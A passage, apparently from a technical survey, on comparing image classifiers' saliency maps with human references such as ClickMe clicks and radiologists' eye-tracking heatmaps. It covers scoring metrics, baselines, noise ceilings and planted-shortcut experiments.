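An experiment with 120 participants also tested whether people can use the clicked parts. Participants briefly saw pictures with only some regions visible and had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. One group saw regions chosen from ClickMe maps and reached its best accuracy when 40% of the marked features, or 6% of the image, were visible. A second group saw regions chosen from Salicon, a set of maps based on the mouse movements of people who looked at pictures without any task. This group reached its best accuracy only when the whole picture was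 visible.

This is stronger evidence than most reference maps have, because it shows that the marked parts are enough for a person to recognise the object. But other parts might also be enough. Players had only seven seconds to paint the most informative parts. Their maps of animals nearly always centred on the face, even for snakes, and their maps of vehicles and other objects favoured the front. A model that recognised a zebra from the stripes on its flank would agree poorly with such a map.

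### From eye movements to a heatmap

Two datasets recur in research on radiologists' gaze. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays, divided equally between normal images, pneumonia and heart failure. REFLACX has 3,032 recordings of five radiologists reading 2,616 X-rays. In both datasets, the radiologists dictated a report while a camera tracked their eyes. Recording gaze takes the expert little extra time because it happens while they read, but good recordings need careful supervision. The REFLACX team recalibrated the tracker at least every 25 cases in the main phase.

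The first of several steps in turning a recording into a reference map is to estimate where on the screen the person is looking. In REFLACX, the tracker did this 1,000 times a second, with an average calibration error of 0.44 degrees of visual angle, or about half a centimetre on the screen. Karargyris and colleagues had a less precise tracker, with an average vertical error of 54 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels high. An error that large can make a look at a small nodule register as a look at the tissue beside it.

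Software then separates *fixations*, when the gaze is nearly still, from the fast jumps between them. In REFLACX, the software detected jumps using thresholds such as a speed of 35 degrees per second. It records an average position and a duration for each fixation. The total duration of the fixations in a region is its *dwell time*. REFLACX also converted screen positions to image positions, since the radiologists could zoom and pan, and discarded recordings with a blink longer than three seconds or with blinks in more than 15% of the data.

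Next, the researchers replace every fixation by a blurred spot and add up the spots. If fixation $k$ has position $f_k$ and duration $d_k$, the heatmap at pixel $p$ is

$$G(p) = \sum_k d_k \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p - f_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The usual width, $\sigma$, is one degree of visual angle, or about 1.2 cm on the REFLACX screen, to allow for uncertainty about the exact position. The heatmap around a single fixation falls to 61% of its peak value at one degree and 14% at two degrees. The sum discards the order of the fixations, and it is the same for one look of 0.6 seconds as for three looks of 0.2 seconds at the same point.

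A heatmap of the whole reading combines everything the radiologist looked for, whereas a classifier's map usually concerns one disease. Timestamps on the dictated words help separate the findings. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that radiologists were most likely to be looking inside the ellipse for an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they finished naming it. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* therefore tests several time windows for collecting the relevant fixations, including ones that start 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds before the mention, with the previous sentence, or at the beginning of the recording.

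Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, used gaze from only the 2.5 seconds before each mention to train GazeX, a model that writes X-ray reports and predicts where a radiologist would look. The most informative moment falls near the start of this window, so the window probably excludes some relevant gaze from just before that moment.

No window fully solves the problem, because nobody knows what each fixation was for. In *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider three possibilities. Radiologists might work through a checklist of findings, respond to whatever catches their eye, or scan the whole image and then concentrate on one finding at a time. Suppose a radiologist mentions an enlarged heart after 10 seconds and fluid around the lung after 20. A fixation at 5 seconds could be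 relevant to both findings if they were responding to whatever caught their eye, but would count only towards the finding they were checking if they were following a checklist. Pham and colleagues could not rule out any of the three possibilities, so they built a separate set of labels for each from the same recordings.

### Looking at a region without using it

Radiologists look at many places where they find nothing. They often follow a routine that covers the airways, lungs, heart, diaphragm and any foreign objects, to avoid missing anything. Karargyris and colleagues observed that on normal X-rays, where there was no abnormality to settle on, their radiologist's gaze skipped around the image without focus. The gaze heatmap of such a reading still has peaks, but they do not mark evidence of disease.

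Looking at healthy tissue can also be part of the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues describe radiologists who looked at a cloudy area at the base of the left lung and then at the same place on the right to compare the two. A gaze heatmap would include the right side, which an outline of the lesion would leave out, but the heatmap wouldn't show whether the comparison affected the diagnosis.

Conversely, a low value on the heatmap is weak evidence that a region played no part, because people take in coarse information from well outside the point they are looking at. For example, a radiologist might notice an enlarged heart mainly from its overall outline, without looking at the outline for long. Pham and colleagues allow for peripheral vision by giving their model a low-resolution version of the whole image as well as detail at each fixation.

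Much of a gaze heatmap reflects habit. In REFLACX, a radiologist's heatmap had a correlation of 0.380 with the ellipses they drew on the same X-ray. The researchers also averaged the gaze over all the X-rays, adjusted the average to the position of each patient's lungs and heart, and compared it with the same ellipses. The correlation was still 0.326, although this average contained almost no information about the individual patient.

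Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues found the same problem when they compared radiologists with one another in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021). On 91 X-rays, one radiologist's heatmap had an average correlation of 0.632 with the combined heatmap of the other four. A plain mask covering the lungs scored 0.637. To correct for habit, the researchers subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all X-rays. The radiologists' score fell to 0.028, and the mask's to −0.187. On normal X-rays the radiologists' score was −0.056, so their gaze resembled the average over all X-rays more than it resembled their colleagues' gaze on the same X-ray.

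The correction may be somewhat too harsh, because an average over all X-rays contains far less noise than an average over four readings and so has an advantage in the subtraction. Still, it shows that a raw correlation with gaze can prove little. After the correction, Grad-CAM maps from one of the classifiers scored 0.029, and the researchers concluded that such maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's. That standard was easy to meet because the human score was also close to zero.

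### How far people agree

Agreement between people limits how well a model can be expected to match any one of them, and it varies greatly with what they mark. All five REFLACX radiologists read a shared set of X-rays, so the researchers could compare which abnormalities they reported and where they drew the ellipses. The table gives results from the second phase, after the radiologists had discussed their earlier disagreements. The first number is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on whether the abnormality is present (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The second is intersection over union, the area two ellipses share divided by the total area they cover.

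| Abnormality | Agreement on presence | Agreement on location |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart outline | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Ground-glass opacity (hazy lung) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Pleural abnormality (lining of the lung) | 0.67 | 0.27 |

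An overlap of 0.37 means that two outlines of equal size share about 54% of their area. The radiologists' boxes around the whole of the lungs and heart had an overlap of 0.92, so they agreed much more on the location of a large organ than on the edges of a diffuse abnormality. A single expert's outline of consolidation is therefore a poor standard for judging a model that highlights a slightly different part of the lung.

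The location figures also overstate how well the radiologists agreed, because they cover only X-rays on which at least two of them reported the abnormality as possible or more likely. This leaves out much of the disagreement about pulmonary oedema, since the radiologists hardly agreed beyond chance on whether it was present. Kappa values can be low partly because some abnormalities are rare in the sample.

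Measured agreement between people's gaze depends heavily on how researchers compare it. In the GazeX preprint, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared five radiologists' gaze paths on 41 X-rays. The average correlation was 0.55 for horizontal and 0.58 for vertical position, which they call moderate agreement. These correlations measure whether two people's gaze moves left and right, or up and down, in step. They ignore a constant offset, so two radiologists could score highly while looking at different points.

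The published version omits these two figures and reports an average cosine similarity of more than 90% between the radiologists' heatmaps. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two maps with positive values everywhere. For example, two four-cell maps with values 3, 3, 1, 1 and 3, 1, 3, 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but a correlation of zero. The heatmaps in GazeX were also smoothed and simplified into a few clusters, which removes many of the differences between readers. All these gaze figures come from REFLACX recordings of the same five radiologists, so they do not independently confirm one another.

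The ClickMe players agreed with each other about as well as the radiologists did on raw gaze. Two players' blurred maps of the same picture had an average rank correlation of 0.58. Part of this agreement was also habit, since maps of two different pictures by two different players had a correlation of 0.18. But most of the players' agreement was specific to the picture, unlike the radiologists' agreement. A plausible reason is that chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in roughly the same place, while the position and shape of objects vary widely in photographs.

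### Evidence that experts leave out

Experts can outline only what they notice, and their instructions exclude some of that. The REFLACX radiologists chose from a list of abnormalities and drew no ellipses for findings they had to enter as "other". They also drew none for support devices such as tubes and wires, although they reported devices on about 45% of the X-rays in the main phase. Gaze data covers some of these gaps because radiologists do look at devices. However, a gaze heatmap may then mark a tube used to treat a disease as relevant, even though a model can use that tube as a shortcut for predicting the disease.

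In the study by Lee and colleagues, the five radiologists missed an average of 20% of the findings that a majority of them reported. This probably understates how much they missed, since each radiologist's own report counted towards the majority. In one case, only one of the five reported a cloudy area behind the heart. A reference based on the majority would leave it out, and a model that used that area would seem to rely on the wrong evidence. A reference that included everything anyone marked would avoid this, but it would also include individual mistakes.

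The expert and the model may also have different tasks. Karargyris and colleagues took their pneumonia and heart failure labels from the hospital's final diagnoses, which doctors reached using laboratory tests and examinations. Their radiologist had only the X-ray and knew only that it came from an emergency department. He mentioned pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the original reports did, though he described visible findings such as lung opacity about as often. A classifier trained on the final diagnoses might find a valid sign in the image that he did not recognise, and a reference map of his gaze can't show whether such a sign is valid.

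### Predicted gaze in place of a person

Because human references are scarce, researchers have trained models to predict them. *Modeling radiologists' cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin* uses both chest X-ray datasets to predict the sequence of a radiologist's fixations. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) presents CoGaze, a model whose predicted heatmaps resemble radiologists' own in the paper's examples. GazeX, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, produced heatmaps with an average cosine similarity of 0.872 to the radiologists' heatmaps. It missed 27% of the findings in the majority vote, while the radiologists missed 20%.

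These results do not yet justify using predicted gaze as a reference. A predictor can score well by marking where radiologists usually look, as the plain lung mask did, so researchers need to compare it with the average heatmap before relying on it for individual patients. The GazeX evaluation also included no rare diseases, for which the usual pattern of gaze is least likely to help.

More seriously, the gaze predictor is itself an image model and may have learned its own shortcuts. GazeX, CoGaze and many chest X-ray classifiers use MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a single hospital. If a classifier and a gaze predictor both respond to some peculiarity of that hospital's images, their maps will agree because they share an error.

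A general vision-language model that wasn't trained on gaze data may also mark evidence for a finding that isn't there. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL, the model on which they built GazeX, reported increased lung volume on an X-ray that showed signs of collapsed lung tissue. If a region it marked for that finding were used as the reference, a classifier that correctly ignored the region would score badly.

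## How agreement between the two maps is scored

A box or outline divides an image into relevant and irrelevant pixels, while a gaze heatmap gives every pixel a value. Researchers use different formulas for these two kinds of reference, and the same model map can score well under one formula and poorly under another.

A small example shows how. Divide an image into 4 × 4 cells and take the four central cells as the reference region. The model map is

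$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.28 & \epsilon & \epsilon & \epsilon\\ \epsilon & 0.15 & 0.15 & \epsilon\\ \epsilon & 0.15 & 0.15 & \epsilon\\ \epsilon & \epsilon & \epsilon & \epsilon\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{0.12}{11} \approx 0.011.$$

The values add up to 1. The central cells hold 0.60 of the total, and one corner, where a copyright tag might be, holds 0.28. The other 11 cells share the remaining 0.12.

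### Scores for a marked region

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the researcher first has to turn the model map into one by choosing a threshold. If $G$ is the reference region and $S$ the set of cells above the threshold,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}.$$

At a threshold of 0.1, $S$ contains the central cells and the corner, and IoU is 4/5 = 0.80. At 0.2, $S$ contains only the corner, and IoU is 0.

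There is no standard threshold. For gradient maps, Bang and colleagues keep values more than one standard deviation above the map's mean. In the example, that threshold is 0.144, so the central cells are barely above it. If the corner had 0.32 and the central cells 0.14 each, the threshold would rise to 0.149 and IoU would drop from 0.80 to 0, although the map would hardly have changed.

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) keeps the top 30% of values instead. This fixes the size of $S$, which limits the score. If the reference region covers 1.4% of the image, IoU cannot exceed 1.4/30, or about 0.05, even when the map covers the region completely. The paper also notes that IoU can be too high for a map that covers one large target but misses several small ones.

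The *pointing game* needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside the reference region and a miss otherwise:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max_i M_i \in G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The example is a miss because the corner has the highest value. The score for a dataset is the number of hits divided by the number of images. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) calls the misses arguably the most informative cases, since they suggest that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the picture. The list of misses may therefore be more useful than the score for finding shortcuts. IoU and the pointing game can disagree on a single image, as they do here at a threshold of 0.1, but Bang and colleagues found that the two measures ranked models similarly (rank correlation 0.902).

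*Relevance mass accuracy* uses all the values:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}.$$

In the example, the score is 0.60. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) proposed this score for computer-generated scenes in which the relevant object is known. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls the same ratio the energy-based pointing game when the region is a box.

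Relevance mass requires a single non-negative value per pixel, but many map methods produce a positive or negative value for each of the three colour channels. For a pixel with values of 0.3, −0.3 and 0, adding the values gives 0, while adding their absolute values gives 0.6. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best result for each map method. That is reasonable when comparing map methods, but doing the same when checking a model for shortcuts would make them easier to miss.

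The same paper proposed *relevance rank accuracy*, which is the fraction of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. In the example, the four highest cells are the corner and three central cells, so the score is 0.75.

### Shared Interest

A low IoU can mean that the map highlights only part of the region or that it also highlights a lot outside it. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, distinguish these cases with two further scores:

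$$\mathrm{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the reference region that the map highlights. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region. The definitions imply

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{GTC}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SC}} - 1,$$

so IoU treats the two kinds of mismatch alike. A map that highlights a quarter of a horse and nothing else has an IoU of 0.25. So does a map that highlights the whole horse and an area of background three times as large. Only the map with the background suggests a shortcut, and saliency coverage separates the two, at 1 and 0.25.

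Boggust and colleagues combine the three scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight categories:

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

In their examples, an ImageNet classifier recognised a tractor mainly from its tyre (sufficient subset), a streetcar from the vehicle and the tracks (context dependent), and a snowmobile from a helmet (sufficient context). The categories for wrong predictions sometimes revealed problems with the labels. One confuser was a picture labelled "moped" that the model classified as a motor scooter. One distractor was a picture of a moped in front of a church, which the model classified as "church".

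The "sufficient context" and "context dependent" categories are the most useful for finding shortcuts that lie outside the reference region. Both contain only correct predictions, so a developer who examines only the model's errors will miss them. But a picture in either category is only a possible example of a shortcut, because context such as tracks under a streetcar may be reasonable evidence.

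The categories also depend on the threshold. If the prediction in the grid example was correct, the image counts as human aligned at a threshold of 0.1 and as sufficient context at 0.2. Boggust and colleagues describe their method as robust to this choice. They used one kind of threshold for images and another for text, and found the same eight patterns with both. An individual image can still change category when the threshold changes.

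### Scores for gaze

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analyses the scores that researchers use to test predictions of where people look. Some scores compare the model map with a blurred heatmap of gaze, and others compare it with the individual fixation points. Let $P$ be the model map and $Q$ the gaze heatmap, each scaled to sum to 1.

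*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two maps rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P, Q)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_Q}.$$

*Spearman correlation* is the same formula applied to the ranks of the values, so it measures only whether the two maps order the pixels alike. *Histogram similarity* adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i).$$

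*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how badly the model map approximates the gaze heatmap, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i}.$$

In practice, researchers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

*Normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS) uses the fixation points $f_1, \dots, f_N$. It is the average value of the model map at those points, in standard deviations above the map's mean $\mu_P$:

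$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{P(f_k) - \mu_P}{\sigma_P}.$$

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher value on the model map than a randomly chosen pixel that nobody fixated, with ties counting as half.

To apply these scores to the grid, suppose people looked equally at the four central cells and nowhere else. The table compares the original map with a second map that also has 0.15 on each central cell but spreads the other 0.40 evenly over the 12 outer cells, so it has no peak on the tag.

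| Score | Suitable reference | Peak in the corner | No peak outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 0.1 | Mask or box | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| IoU, threshold 0.2 | Mask or box | 0 | 0 |
| Pointing game | Mask or box | Miss | Hit |
| Relevance mass | Mask or box | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rank accuracy | Mask or box | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | Heatmap | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Heatmap or click map | 0.77 | 1.00 |
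| Histogram similarity | Heatmap | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | Heatmap | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NSS | Fixation points | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| AUC | Fixation points | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Relevance mass, histogram similarity and KL divergence are the same for both maps. In this example they depend only on the values in the central cells, so they do not distinguish between a map with the rest of its total concentrated on a tag and one with it spread over the background. Pearson correlation and NSS are affected by the peak. However, the second map has a perfect correlation even though 40% of its total is outside the region, because correlation ignores a constant background.

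A single small tag can dominate the map without lowering AUC much, because AUC uses only the order of the values. If the corner had 0.90, the central cells had 0.02 each and the other cells shared the remaining 0.02, AUC would still be 0.92, although relevance mass would be only 0.08.

KL divergence mainly penalises a map for leaving out places where people looked. Bylinskii and colleagues took human gaze heatmaps and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map, while Pearson correlation fell only from 1 to 0.85. KL divergence is therefore a poor choice for finding shortcuts, because a model that uses half of the valid evidence and nothing else may score worse than one that spreads its attention over the whole picture.

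Pearson correlation and NSS are therefore better suited to gaze, and Bylinskii and colleagues recommend them for general comparisons in which the maps are not meant as probabilities. NSS uses the fixations directly, whereas the correlation also depends on how much the researcher chose to blur them, which is arbitrary. None of the scores in the table takes distance into account, so a peak just outside the region counts the same as one in the far corner. Earth mover's distance measures how far the values of one map would have to move to produce the other, so it penalizes small errors in recorded gaze position less. It also penalizes a model less for relying on a shortcut right next to the object.

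*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) notes that different scores often rank models differently. Their values are not comparable even when the rankings agree. Knights reports that the maps of one ResNet-50 had a Pearson correlation of 0.39 with human gaze, a histogram similarity of 0.59 and an AUC of 0.74. The AUC looks much better than the correlation partly because its chance level is 0.5 instead of 0.

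### What a map scores without looking at the evidence

The simplest baseline is the area of the reference region. A map with the same value everywhere has a relevance mass equal to the share $a$ of the image that the region covers, and a random point falls inside it with the same probability. In the grid, $a$ is 0.25, so a relevance mass of 0.60 is 2.4 times the chance level. The ratio $\mu$ from the horse study corrects for area. If all values are positive and $m$ is the relevance mass,

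$$\mu = \frac{(1-m)/(1-a)}{m/a},$$

which is 1 at chance level and 0.22 in the example.

The area of the reference mask can account for most of the difference in scores between datasets. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) scored 11 networks with five map methods on three datasets. Rank accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 for photographs of pets, from 0.20 to 0.38 for covid-19 X-rays, and from 0.01 to 0.03 for X-rays of pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung. The masks covered an average of 29.7%, 18.1% and 1.4% of the image, so random maps would have produced much the same pattern. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax models may use cues outside the marked regions, but acknowledge that the small masks could also lower the scores. The best pneumothorax result was about 2.4 times chance,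 compared with 1.5 times for pets.

They also propose *dual-polarity precision*, a score for maps that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. It averages the share of positive values inside the region and the share of negative values outside it. A random map puts a share $a$ of its positive values inside and $1-a$ of its negative values outside, so it scores 0.5 whatever the region's size. But a map with 90% of both its positive and its negative values inside the region also scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Integrated gradients scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network on every dataset, but this score can't be used to tell whether those maps were random or had positive and negative values mixed together.

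Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so their dual-polarity precision is half their relevance mass. Cedro and Chlebus give Grad-CAM's baseline as 0 and consider its results on the pet photographs clearly higher. However, a uniform map would score half the fraction of the image that the region covers, or about 0.15, which is close to the lowest Grad-CAM result of 0.155.

Large reference regions can also hide differences between models. Bang and colleagues compared smile classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. The strongest pixel fell on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one classifier and 0.2% for another. Both scored above 99% when the reference was the skin, which covers most of the face.

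A second baseline is a blob in the middle of the picture. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and people tend to look at the centre. *CAMERAS* (2021) reports that always pointing at the centre scored 69.6% in the pointing game on one benchmark and 27.8% on another. In the grid, a map with 0.25 on each central cell would get a perfect relevance mass without using any information about the picture.

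A third is the reference map from another image. If the model map agrees with it as well as with the correct one, the agreement comes from where people usually look or where objects usually are. Bylinskii and colleagues calculated all three kinds of baseline for 300 photographs that 39 people each viewed for two seconds:

| Map compared with human gaze | Pearson | Histogram similarity | NSS | AUC |
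|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gaze on another photograph | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Central blob | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| One person's gaze | 0.53 | 0.38 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| Estimate for unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 |

The blob predicted gaze almost as well as a real person who had seen the photograph, as measured by AUC. It did better than the person on histogram similarity, because one person's few fixations leave most of the heatmap empty. Pearson correlation and NSS separated the person from the blob more clearly. *Shuffled AUC* removes the advantage of the centre by comparing fixated pixels with places where people looked in other images. The blob scored 0.51 on this measure, and the person scored 0.64. Shuffled AUC also penalises a model that correctly uses an object in the centre, so it is best reported alongside ordinary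 AUC.

Click maps need the same controls. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel, Felipe and colleagues compared gradient maps from 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. They also scored the average ClickMe map, using the same map for every picture, and only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher. A positive correlation with people's clicks is therefore weak evidence that a network used the same parts of a particular object as people did.

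The last baseline is an untrained copy of the network, whose attention map can agree with the human reference in ways that neither the region's area nor a central blob would explain.

### The noise ceiling

Disagreement between people puts a ceiling on a model's score. To calculate it, suppose that each person's map is $H = T + E$, where $T$ is a pattern common to everyone and $E$ is individual noise, unrelated to $T$, to other people's noise and to the model map $M$. The correlation between two people is then

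$$r = \mathrm{corr}(H_1, H_2) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(T)}{\mathrm{var}(T) + \mathrm{var}(E)}.$$

The noise does not affect the covariance between the model and a person, but it does increase the variance of the person's map, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(M, H) = \mathrm{corr}(M, T)\,\sqrt{r}.$$

A model's correlation with one person's map can therefore be at most $\sqrt{r}$, which it reaches when it reproduces the common pattern exactly. This is higher than the correlation $r$ between two people's maps, because both of those maps contain noise. If two people's maps correlate at 0.64, a perfect model's map would correlate with each of them at 0.80.

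Many researchers nevertheless divide a model's score by the agreement between people. Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players into two random groups 1,000 times, found an average rank correlation of 0.66 between the groups' maps, and divided every network's score by it. The best network reached 38%, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Its correlation with people was therefore 38% of the average correlation between the two groups, not 38% of the highest possible score.

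The maximum is higher still when the reference averages both groups, because averaging reduces noise. The expected correlation between two such full averages is $2r/(1+r)$, or 0.80, and the maximum is the square root of that, 0.89. The network reached about 28% of this maximum. These formulas are exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation. Dividing every network's score by the same maximum keeps their order but changes how close to people they appear.

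Dividing by a ceiling also leaves in whatever agreement comes from habit. A better normalisation subtracts a baseline first:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Bylinskii and colleagues use this form with chance as the baseline. With the AUC values in the table above, one person's gaze scores (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.92 − 0.50) = 0.71. With the central blob as the baseline, it scores only 0.14. A normalised score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the baseline and the ceiling with it.

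A single ceiling for a whole dataset can also be misleading, because human agreement varies by finding. The REFLACX radiologists' outlines overlapped about twice as much for an enlarged heart (IoU 0.75) as for consolidation (0.37), so a model with an IoU of 0.30 would reach 40% of their agreement on the heart but 81% on consolidation.

### What an average hides

If a model uses a shortcut on a fraction $p$ of the images, the average score falls by $p\,(s_0 - s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the average score on those images and $s_0$ the average on the rest. If the tag in the earlier horse classifier example appeared on 2% of the images instead of 20%, it would lower the average only from 0.700 to 0.688. A different threshold or map method would change the average by far more.

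Averages for each class are more informative than an overall average, which can hide a class with very different scores. In the brain-tumour study by Akter and colleagues, the ordinary classifier scored 27.2% overall in the pointing game and 11.2% for relevance mass. For pituitary tumours alone, the figures were 7.1% and 3.2%, although the classifier recognised these tumours with 94.9% accuracy. The low scores do not prove that it used a shortcut. Some of the difference may come from tumour size, so each class needs its own chance level.

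Even an average for one class can hide a rare shortcut, so it helps to sort the individual images by score. In a set of 1,000 images, for example, 20 might carry a tag that pulls the model's map away from the object. A developer who looks at 30 images at random has a 54% chance of seeing none of the 20. The 30 lowest-scoring images will include all 20 if only about ten others score as low. Images on which people disagree will also score low, which is another reason to estimate the ceiling separately for different kinds of image.

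Boggust and colleagues tried sorting with a dermatologist and a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. The references were outlines of the lesions, and the model maps came from LIME, which divides an image into patches and fits a simple model to estimate how each patch affects the prediction. The "sufficient context" category grouped images of lesions that the network had classified as benign because of artefacts elsewhere in the image. These artefacts appeared only in the dataset's benign images. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases but, after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model."

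Boggust and colleagues argue that the dermatologist might have missed this if they had looked at random pictures. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the two methods, and it was a 30-minute session with one person. But when coverage was low because the map extended to the skin around a lesion, the dermatologist thought the network might be detecting something real, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border.

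## Tests on models with a planted shortcut

To test whether a low agreement score indicates a shortcut, researchers must already know which cues a model relies on. They plant a shortcut by adding an artificial cue to the training images of one class. After training a model on these images, they check that its predictions depend on the cue. They can then compare its attention maps with those of a model that learned the task properly.

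### A coloured square and hair colour

The clearest results in favour of the comparison come from two experiments that Bang and colleagues published in 2024. One used MNIST, a collection of small images of white handwritten digits on a black background. The researchers put a 5×5-pixel coloured square in the top left corner of every image. In one version of the training set, the colour indicated the digit, with red for every 0, orange for every 1 and so on, while in the other the colours were random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version, used the gradient as the model map, and took the digit as the reference region.

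| Network | Accuracy, colour matches digit | Accuracy, random colours | Peak on digit | Peak on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.981 | 0.981 | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Shortcut | 0.996 | 0.461 | 4.8% | 93.7% |

On images like its own training data, the shortcut network looks slightly better than the sound one. Randomising the colours reveals the shortcut, and so does the agreement score, which doesn't require anyone to suspect the square first. IoU is also higher for the sound network (0.294) than for the shortcut network (0.087). The attention peak falls on the square far more often than chance would predict, since the square covers only 25 of the image's 784 pixels.

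The map does exaggerate how completely the network relied on colour. With ten digits, a network that followed only the colour would be right on about 10% of the images with random colours, and this one was right on 46%. Suppose it followed the colour on a fraction $q$ of the images and the digit on the rest. Then

$$0.10\,q + 0.98\,(1 - q) = 0.46,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.59$. By this rough estimate the digit decided the answer on about four images in ten, although the map's peak fell on the digit in fewer than one in twenty.

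The other experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as a naturally occurring cue. Bang and colleagues selected training photographs so that black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. They trained one ResNet-50 to recognise smiles on these photographs and another on photographs with balanced hair colours. On test photographs with a 10 to 1 bias, the biased network was 93.6% accurate and the balanced one 91.8%. On balanced test photographs, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the other's was 92.4%. The peak of the biased network's Grad-CAM map was on the mouth in 0% of the photographs.

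Bang and colleagues conclude that the biased network never relies on the mouth, but its errors suggest that this is too strong. A network that used only hair colour would misclassify every face with a rare combination of hair colour and expression, but this one classified 15% of one rare group and 47% of the other correctly. It must also have used something else that goes with smiling, and the peak of the map did not show whether that was the mouth.

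The balanced network's peak fell on the mouth, the reference region, in only 26.3% of photographs, compared with 0% for the other network. A developer who had trained only the balanced network would lack that comparison and might well suspect a shortcut. No general threshold can replace the comparison, because scores also depend on the map method. In the researchers' survey of 195 ImageNet models, IoU stayed below about 0.2 with gradients but reached 0.6 with Grad-CAM.

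These results also give a first estimate of how strong the evidence from a single image is. For the digits, a peak outside the reference region favours the shortcut by a factor of 0.952/0.301, or 3.2. For the smiles, the factor is only 1/0.737, or 1.4. A peak inside the region is stronger evidence, favouring the sound digit network by a factor of 0.699/0.048, or about 15. It is this strong because Bang and colleagues put the square away from the digit so that a map could distinguish the two.

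A relative comparison also needs a sound model to compare with. Bang and colleagues had one because they knew the cue and could remove its correlation with the label, but a developer who could do that would already know the cue and would not need the score to find it. A developer who does not know the cue can compare several candidate models, but all of them may have learned the same shortcut. Sound models also differ, since the smile classifier whose peak almost never fell on the mouth was also trained on balanced data.

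### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested whether maps help someone who does not know what cue to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for osteoarthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they gave one class a cue, which was a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put the initials on images of children before puberty.

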